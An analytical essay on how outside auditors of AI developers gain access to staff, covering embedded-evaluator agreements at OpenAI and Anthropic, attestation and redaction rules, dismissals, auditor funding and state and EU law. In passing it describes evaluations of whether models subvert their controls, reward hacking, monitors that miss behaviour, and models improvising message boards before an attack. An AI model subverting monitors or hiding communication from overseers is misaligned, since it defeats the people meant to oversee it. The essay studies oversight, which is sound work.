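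They also point out the opposite danger, that auditors who look only at governance may form a picture that has little to do with the technology. This is the cheapest kind of audit because it can rely mostly on interviews, documents and walkthroughs. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and its incident-handling procedures, but attackers still got in through known flaws that nobody had fixed. An auditor who interviewed Equifax's managers about those procedures could have been impressed.

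Gomez and colleagues think a company's own auditors have an advantage here because they stay long enough to learn how safety work really happens. Outsiders know less about the company but look more independent, and frightened employees may find them easier to trust. The proposal favours a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists. For staff framings, it might be sensible for the insiders to explain the vocabulary and the outsiders to conduct the interviews. Even then, access to "operational information" does not guarantee that auditors can choose whom they interview. A developer could select all 30 interviewees itself, even if it opened its incident records and walked the auditors through every procedure.

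## What access to staff have developers granted, and what may auditors publish?

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Who chose the interviewees would hardly matter to an assessor with that access, since employees can message any colleague, search old discussions and overhear complaints at lunch. The agreements that OpenAI announced two months later allow far less contact with staff. Apollo Research has also accepted a rule that will probably keep much of what staff tell it out of its reports.

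### What the two companies promised

The pledges went well beyond what OpenAI had offered a year earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI described giving METR, Apollo and other testers early versions of its o3 model, and reporting their findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay on controlling the speed of AI development. thezvi recounts that Anthropic pledged to give such evaluators employee-level access, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made the same pledge on 12 September. Apollo Research understood the companies to be offering employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

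"Employee-like" access can mean several things. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that people who evaluate unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". This standard covers systems, and it is narrower than it sounds, because a researcher who studies monitoring at a large company may never see the board's minutes or another team's budget. But under almost any reading of "employee-like", an assessor would not need permission to talk to someone at the next desk.

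On 29 September, Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it announced a pilot with less access than that. The two positions may be consistent, since an evaluator can think a pilot inadequate and still learn more by joining it than by staying outside, and Apollo has described the pilot as a first step towards broader rights.

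### The terms so far

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It will pay for Accenture's work, but it has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

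On paper, this is the broadest access to staff that any developer has offered. But "speak with staff" could mean anything from moving freely around the office to ten meetings with a manager present, and much also depends on whether Accenture can publish what it hears. So far, METR's interviews and Slack polls at Anthropic are better evidence of what the company will allow. Anthropic does have some control over some of METR's publications. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

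OpenAI described its four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table includes these agreements and Accenture's arrangement. Its sources are the announcements by Apollo Research and Transluce, the parts of OpenAI's post that thezvi quotes, and press reports, including UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A dash means that press coverage doesn't give the term.

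| | Accenture (at Anthropic) | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How Anthropic trains, builds and deploys models | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Models' internal workings during training |
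| Duration | – | Four months | – | Six weeks, from early December | – |
| Team | Led by Faculty | Six people | – | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Interpretability researchers |
| Conversations with staff | Yes, limits unclear | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | None mentioned | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | – |
| Internal Slack | – | No | No | No | No |
| What the developer can keep out of reports | Not settled | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
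| Planned reports | Not settled | Two | – | One public report; a full version for a board committee | Findings as the work progresses |

The four OpenAI assessors have different jobs. Apollo Research will examine four claims that it thinks any developer must be able to make with confidence before it continues building frontier models. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists them: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, no model has attempted it during internal use, and someone would detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI will let Apollo see training data, the rewards in training runs, the models' reasoning, and records of when staff intervened in training. Apollo had asked for something close to these intervention records in its proposal for training-run assessments.

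METR will examine one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. But OpenAI says in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed. According to thezvi, that proposal included the analysis of internal incidents. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but not yet on what it will cover.

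Transluce has described its own limits most fully, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will review selected tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), along with many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety cases. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the unredacted findings.

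Goodfire's work is the least like an audit, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to debug models and make them safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Goodfire's researchers will presumably talk to OpenAI's staff often, but as colleagues working on a technical problem.

thezvi points out that none of the four auditors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo comes closest, because it can hardly judge whether OpenAI would detect subversion without learning something about the people who read the alarms. But none of Apollo's four claims covers whether those people would then stop a launch.

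### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo should hear a lot from staff at OpenAI, since six people working full-time for four months put in a total of about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack. But under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI provides a formal attestation or Apollo can establish the information independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

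OpenAI also has a right to request redactions. A statement subject only to redaction stays in the report unless OpenAI objects, while one that requires attestation stays out unless OpenAI vouches for it. For example, OpenAI's researchers told METR that models had been improvising message boards well before the Hugging Face attack, which METR could hardly have established by itself. OpenAI could have had the remark redacted, but it appeared in METR's report. Under Apollo's rule, somebody at OpenAI would have had to sign a statement that it was true before the remark could be published.

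Suppose, for example, that an engineer on Apollo's approved list makes three remarks over coffee. She says her team switched off a monitor for six days last month. She adds that she thinks the monitor misses most of what it's supposed to catch, and that she isn't sure she would make a fuss if it flagged something in the week of a launch.

The first remark states a fact, which Apollo can probably publish. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo access to its monitoring systems and the behaviours they flag, so Apollo can look for a six-day gap. If it finds one, it can cite the records without mentioning the engineer. OpenAI might ask to redact some of the evidence, but it has agreed not to do so simply because the finding is unfavourable. If the gap involves a model or period outside the agreed scope, Apollo may need an attestation from OpenAI instead. This shouldn't be difficult to get, because somebody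 at OpenAI can check the log in a few minutes and sign.

Her second remark contains two claims, that the monitor misses things and that an engineer who works with it doesn't trust it. Apollo can test the first by trying to get bad behaviour past the monitor, and can publish the result as its own finding. The second matters separately because people tend to respond slowly to an alarm they don't believe in, even when it works. Apollo could establish her distrust from a message she sent a colleague about it, but it can't search Slack. OpenAI could attest to her opinion only after asking her.

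The third remark is a worry about something that hasn't happened, so no log can confirm it. Apollo could look for an earlier launch at which somebody let an alarm pass, but one case wouldn't show what this engineer expects of herself now. OpenAI would have to certify that one of its staff might keep quiet about a warning, which few companies would do. Asking OpenAI to do so would also reveal that somebody had made the remark. OpenAI selects the people Apollo may talk to, so if only three of them worked on monitoring, it could make a good guess at who said it.

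More interviews might not help. Even if nine colleagues shared the engineer's worry, Apollo probably couldn't treat the ten accounts as independent evidence, because all of them would come from discussions with employees. Most social scientists, by contrast, would consider that agreement a solid finding about the team. The NRC's assessors also need a second source for what one interviewee tells them, but they don't need the plant's owner to agree.

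Staff framings are therefore harder to publish than facts. Apollo can usually find evidence of a fact about a monitor without relying on the person who mentioned it. But the monitor's meaning to the people who use it appears mainly in their conversations and messages to each other, and Apollo can't freely publish the conversations or search the messages. An employee who confides a framing also takes a bigger risk, because an opinion is easier to trace to one person than a date in a log is.

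### How much a refusal tells readers

Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is valuable, but it is worth much more for facts than for framings. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI has a serious problem with some part of its monitoring. Apollo then reports that OpenAI declined to attest to a simple fact, such as whether a monitor was running on a given date. Say OpenAI would refuse 90% of the time if there were a serious problem and 5% of the time if there weren't, because it has little reason to withhold a harmless date. The reader should now think a serious problem much more likely than not:

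(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

If the statement is about how staff feel, OpenAI's lawyers might refuse to sign 40% of the time even when nothing is wrong, since a company can't easily vouch for how its employees feel. With 40% in place of 5%, a refusal raises the probability of a serious problem only from 20% to 36%. These numbers are invented, but a refusal should be weaker evidence whenever a company has innocent reasons to refuse. OpenAI could also attest to reassuring statements about morale and decline the others. Even if Apollo disclosed each refusal, readers would see the reassuring statements in full but only an outline of the rest.

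The rule has advantages. It keeps stray remarks out of the news, and an employee may talk more freely if she knows that Apollo can't publish her words. A signed attestation also gives outsiders something to hold OpenAI to later, though it could still be wrong, as Anthropic's written answer to METR about its training methods was. The rule, as quoted, also doesn't stop Apollo from using the engineer's worry to decide where to look next, which may be the most useful thing an interview can offer.

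Still, Apollo and OpenAI could have had most of these benefits with a less restrictive rule. The Baker Panel published what refinery workers believed, presented it as belief, and gave BP no veto. Under a similar rule, Apollo could write that 9 of the 14 people it interviewed doubted the monitor, and OpenAI could reply in the same report that the doubts were misplaced. Readers would then know what staff thought without having to assume they were right.

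### Three dismissals

On 1 October, between the September pledges and the November agreements, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential material, according to *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026). The alleged recipient was an outside AI safety group, according to the headline of *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info* (Washenko, 2026). OpenAI said the three had broken company protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

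All three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, according to thezvi. Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical point of contact for the two outside groups involved. Another, Mikita Balesni, later wrote about seeing external auditors negotiate with OpenAI, in the week of the departure, over small improvements to their access. Balesni asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's public promise, and "Nobody had a good answer".

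These accounts don't establish why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. Both sides may be describing the same act accurately, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while helping an investigation that the company invited. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, whether the recipients already had permission to see it, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that didn't involve evaluators. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) takes the firings as proof that self-policing is risky. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he knows the subject well but isn't neutral.

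The dismissals could make audits harder even if they were justified. Suppose Apollo asks an approved engineer about a training run, and the honest answer involves a second run that Apollo has no permission to study. She has to decide on the spot how much she may say, knowing that three colleagues who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs over what they shared. The safe choice is to say less than the rules allow, and Apollo would have no way of noticing. thezvi makes a similar point about a possible chilling effect.

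A developer that wanted candid interviews could reduce this risk fairly easily by giving each interviewee written permission to discuss a list of topics and promising not to fire them for an honest mistake about the limits. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its security incidents includes the first half of this, permission for employees to share confidential information.

### The critics and OpenAI's replies

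Many AI safety researchers called OpenAI's programme a retreat from Altman's promise, and the three dismissed employees agreed. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to walk back quietly. He argued that auditors need the access of an employee "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". OpenAI has not adopted that standard. It says it gives assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

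Critics object most to OpenAI's control over interviews. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She presumably meant Apollo and Transluce, because OpenAI says that both have access to researchers "who can provide context". Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots", but if OpenAI picks the employees, it may pick people who share its blind spots.

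OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and UA.News reports that Apollo can suggest candidates. This is a real concession, but Apollo can ask only for people it has heard of, and the person it most needs to speak to may be a junior engineer whose name appears in no document. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to correct a date won't mind that much, but one who is afraid of her manager probably won't come forward. By contrast, employees who volunteered through METR's open call on Slack at Anthropic could talk to METR privately.

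The lack of access to Slack makes this worse, because messages are the obvious substitute for interviews. Von Arx invited people to imagine being an employee with no Slack who could discuss company information only with approved coworkers. In a case from September, OpenAI employees wrote in emails that they worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Such emails are good evidence of how staff frame a problem, and they would also avoid the attestation rule, since Apollo could cite them instead of a conversation. An assessor without access to messages depends on somebody on the approved list mentioning them.

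OpenAI has fair reasons to restrict access to messages. A company's Slack contains passwords, personal matters, legal advice and details of unreleased models, and staff who never agreed to take part in an audit have written most of it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". These grounds are sensible but broad enough to cover almost anything, so a lot depends on who applies them. OpenAI could also have granted limited access, for example by opening only the channels where staff discuss monitoring alarms, or by letting assessors search on site and take away notes but no copies. It already plans to have assessors work in a secure environment at its offices.

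The objection about narrow scope is stronger for METR than for the others, because METR had published what it wanted and OpenAI acknowledges offering less. A narrow scope may be sensible for Transluce, since six weeks is about long enough to judge a set of tests but not to learn how a company makes decisions. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, objects that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI give each assessor different terms. But some variation is unavoidable, because someone who studies a model's internals needs different tools from someone who reviews tests. The variation in publication rights is harder to defend. If Apollo can safely publish a finding about an internal model after redactions, it isn't obvious why Transluce can't publish anything on such models.

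OpenAI also says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, which is mostly true, and Anthropic says much the same. But OpenAI could draw on the principles Apollo published in September and the proposal METR published in October, and Transluce will report its working conditions under an existing standard, AEF-1. OpenAI had to make choices because there was no industry standard, but that doesn't explain why so many of those choices left it in control of which staff the assessors meet.

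OpenAI's best reply is that this is only a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company is giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Her description seems fair for models and training data, since in 2025 the same assessors mostly got early copies of a model. It also makes sense to start with a few people and see whether anything leaks.

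Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, in which Transluce will spend about eight weeks at OpenAI with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. Transluce will have good reason to ask for interviews with the people involved in those decisions. It has the right to publish the requests that OpenAI declines during the pilot, so readers should know by early 2027 how OpenAI responds when an assessor asks for more access.

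## Do independence rules and laws secure access to staff?

An auditor that wants to choose its own interviewees can refuse to work on other terms only if it can afford to lose the job. Otherwise it needs a law requiring the developer to agree. Auditors can't yet rely much on refusing work or on the law. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

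### Who pays the auditors

METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. But METR has disclosed that free use of the companies' models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them, and that it shares a research centre with some of their staff. Some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Robin Bloomfield, who co-founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

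Friendships with staff can help an auditor, since people tell friends things they wouldn't tell a stranger. But the auditor then hears mostly from one social circle, and may find it hard to write that a friend's team is careless.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture built around Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before that, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so its evaluators would still be assessing a business partner if they moved to OpenAI.

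Suppose a consultancy earns $1 million for an audit and $50 million a year from other work connected with the same developer. If a harsh report carried a 5% chance of losing the other work, the expected loss would be $2.5 million in the first year, more than twice the audit fee. These figures are invented, but they show why it isn't enough to ban payments that depend on the findings, since the audit fee here is the same whatever the report concludes.

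Auditors can have less obvious ties to AI companies too. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, accepts donations from current and former employees of AI companies, though not from executives. Brundage called these donors "people who know where the bodies are buried" in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). These donors may also be more worried than their average colleague. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

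None of these ties proves that an auditor is biased, but each could affect what it learns from staff.

| Tie | Which staff the auditor may hear | How the auditor may read their words |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays the fee | People whom managers suggest, because arguing over names could cost the next contract | Gives the company the benefit of the doubt |
| The two share other business | Teams that the auditor's colleagues already work with | Treats a serious problem as a process to improve |
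| The developer supplies free models and computing power | The researchers who arrange the access | Avoids conclusions that would sour relations |
| Staff and auditors are friends | Friends and their close colleagues | Trusts familiar people too easily |
| Employees donate to the auditor | Staff who are already worried | Mistakes a minority's criticism for the common view |
| The developer can end the work | People the auditor can reach without a dispute | Leaves out a harsh conclusion that it can't fully prove |

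An engineer who says of a monitor, "We're still tuning it," may mean that it works and her team is improving it, or that it has never worked properly. An auditor with a lot to lose could choose the milder reading without being dishonest. A follow-up question would help, as would having someone with no ties to the developer code the same interview notes separately.

Refusing the developer's money doesn't make an auditor fully independent. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post, argues that evaluators are in effect subordinates of the companies because they rely on the companies for access to models. That overstates METR's position, since METR has published doubts about Anthropic's risk reports and kept working with the company. But even without payment, METR worried about deterring other developers when it wrote up the Hugging Face investigation.

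### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, to accept no payment that depends on their findings, and to have funding that continues when the results are unflattering. Tom's Guide pointed out that Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic conflicts with the first of these conditions.

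Several signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, including Transluce, that could gain work if developers ruled out the large consultancies. The conflict they identified is still real, and neither company has said much about it publicly. NPR reported that the press releases about the partnership didn't mention the problem. Anthropic gave no comment, and Accenture referred NPR to the same releases. Anthropic does accept that paying its own evaluator isn't ideal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company called for pooled or government funding in the announcement.

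The letter's signatories also ask for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", which would rule out a manager in the room. They want companies to let evaluators report how their conclusions differ from those of employees. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce accepted a pilot in which OpenAI approves the researchers Transluce meets, which suggests that even the signatories find it hard to insist on these conditions.

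Developers worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion in the autumn was to have employees observe embedded evaluators at work. This might protect source code, but in interviews it would have much the same effect as the company lawyers who sat in on interviews with BP's managers. Another measure was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That rule would make evaluators more dependent on a single developer and give them fewer chances to notice when staff at one company treat as normal something that alarms staff at another.

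Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models operate. Faculty is presumably one of the new firms. If so, the evaluator with the closest commercial ties to Anthropic also has the least freedom to publish. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

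### Paying auditors from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a fund that selects and pays the assessors. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed. Each developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies with total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Even the lower figure could pay for several audits of moderate depth, based on Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates.

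Under a fund like this, a developer could no longer pick a lenient auditor, but it could still decide whom the auditor meets. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors need sufficient access and a protected channel for reporting interference. The fund could go further and require every developer to let its auditor choose interviewees at random. But if the fund had no legal backing, a developer that disliked this requirement could stop contributing.

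They also propose that assessors who work with a single company rotate after a set period. Rotation makes an auditor less likely to grow dependent on the company or too sympathetic to it. However, it takes months to learn what a company's staff mean by words such as "exemption", and employees may need about as long to trust an outsider. It might be better to replace part of the team at a time, so that somebody who knows the vocabulary can always explain it to the newcomers.

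Customers and insurers could also insist on audits, as Brundage told Fortune. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster would want to know if engineers distrust a monitor, but it has little reason to publish what it learns.

### What Illinois gives an auditor

In the summer of 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law, SB 315, applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

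Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same scope. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations more generally and an assessment of the developer's internal controls for compliance. The difference matters for staff access because assessing a control is hard without speaking to the people who operate it.

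The law firms describe a right of access to materials. Wilson Sonsini reports that a developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary to complete the audit", including unredacted versions of what it has published. That should cover logs, minutes and probably many internal messages, which can reveal a good deal about how staff understand their work. But an employee's unrecorded opinion isn't ordinarily a "material", so a developer could use that wording to argue against allowing interviews.

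The auditor could reasonably reply that an audit without interviews falls short of the required standard. Skadden notes that the audit must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Financial auditors routinely question a company's staff, though their standards require other evidence to support the answers. This argument is untested, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year may prefer not to make it.

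An audit of compliance also depends on what the developer promised. Frameworks under the Illinois law must cover internal governance, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026). If a developer's framework promised a yearly survey of whether staff feel free to object, the auditor could check that the survey took place and ask for the results, but a developer could avoid this by leaving the promise out.

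The law is stricter about money. Apart from the fee, the auditor and developer can't have any financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the results, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This might bar Accenture from auditing Anthropic under the Act, depending on whether a joint business group counts as a financial interest. The developer still hires the auditor. The public gets a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That summary probably leaves little room for what staff said.

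### California, New York, the EU and the White House

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's existing frontier AI law, SB 53, it regulates what developers disclose about their most advanced models. Crowell & Moring reports that neither state has an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, so an auditor in New York or California still needs the developer's invitation.

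Lawmakers in California proposed two other approaches in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part, while AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state. A body that can withhold a valuable certificate has some leverage when it asks to interview staff. A register could help to exclude auditors with a record of misconduct, but it would not give developers a reason to let auditors speak to staff.

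A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have outside experts judge whether safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). To do that, the experts would need to assess how people would apply a framework under pressure, which goes beyond checking whether a developer kept its own promises.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering staff's own accounts. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most capable models to promote a healthy risk culture, and one example indicator is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns. A company can run such a survey itself, and could run it as badly as Anthropic ran its survey of 16 employees. But an outside auditor could ask to see the questions, the response rate and the results for each team.

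Koivula and Tlaie write that the Code sets out when developers must have independent assessments, while NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them. Both can be right, because the Act is binding law and the Code binds only developers that sign it, which Meta declined to do in 2025. The Code's commitment on outside evaluation concerns tests of models, so it would be a weak basis for demanding interviews about how managers treat bad news.

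The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document with four voluntary measures. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. Reuters reports that the accord doesn't say how these reviews should work, so an auditor can't use it to insist on meeting anyone. According to thezvi, OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, although OpenAI chooses which staff its assessors may meet.

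| Text | Who must comply | What it offers an auditor | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | An annual audit and a right to necessary materials | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published information, but no required audit | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Developers that seek certification | Some leverage for certifying bodies | Introduced in 2025 |
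| California AB 1405 (as introduced) | AI auditors | Enrolment with the state | Introduced in 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Outside model evaluation in some cases; a commitment on risk culture | Published July 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### Whether the law protects staff who talk to auditors

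An auditor with the right to interview employees still needs employees who are willing to risk speaking. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of them wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn". The Hindu's *Ex-OpenAI employees demand greater protection for whistleblowers* reports that they wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. According to Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency*, they asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board,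 regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An outside auditor could serve as that independent organisation.

California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it lets them sue over retaliation, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority to act. A private auditor hired by the developer doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. A cautious employee could also report the concern to the attorney general, but few would do that over a remark made in an interview.

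The law also limits the information it protects, mainly to evidence of a specific and substantial danger to the public or of a breach of the Act. An employee's statement that the company shipped a model without a promised test might well qualify, but a statement that nobody there takes the test seriously probably wouldn't, and neither would an engineer's admission that she might keep quiet about an alarm in launch week. Staff's own accounts are often opinions or predictions, so a whistleblower law could list auditors among the protected recipients and still leave much of what an auditor wants to learn from staff unprotected.

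Whistleblower duties in Illinois start on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights the law's stronger requirements for internal reporting. A good internal channel may get a problem fixed sooner than an audit would, but it is less useful to an employee who thinks the people running the channel are part of the problem.

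The evaluators' letter asks for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but doesn't ask the same for the employees who talk to them. Legislators could protect employees' good-faith answers in a required audit, whether or not those answers reveal a danger or a breach. An engineer could then say what she thinks of a monitor without first working out whether her opinion counts as whistleblowing.
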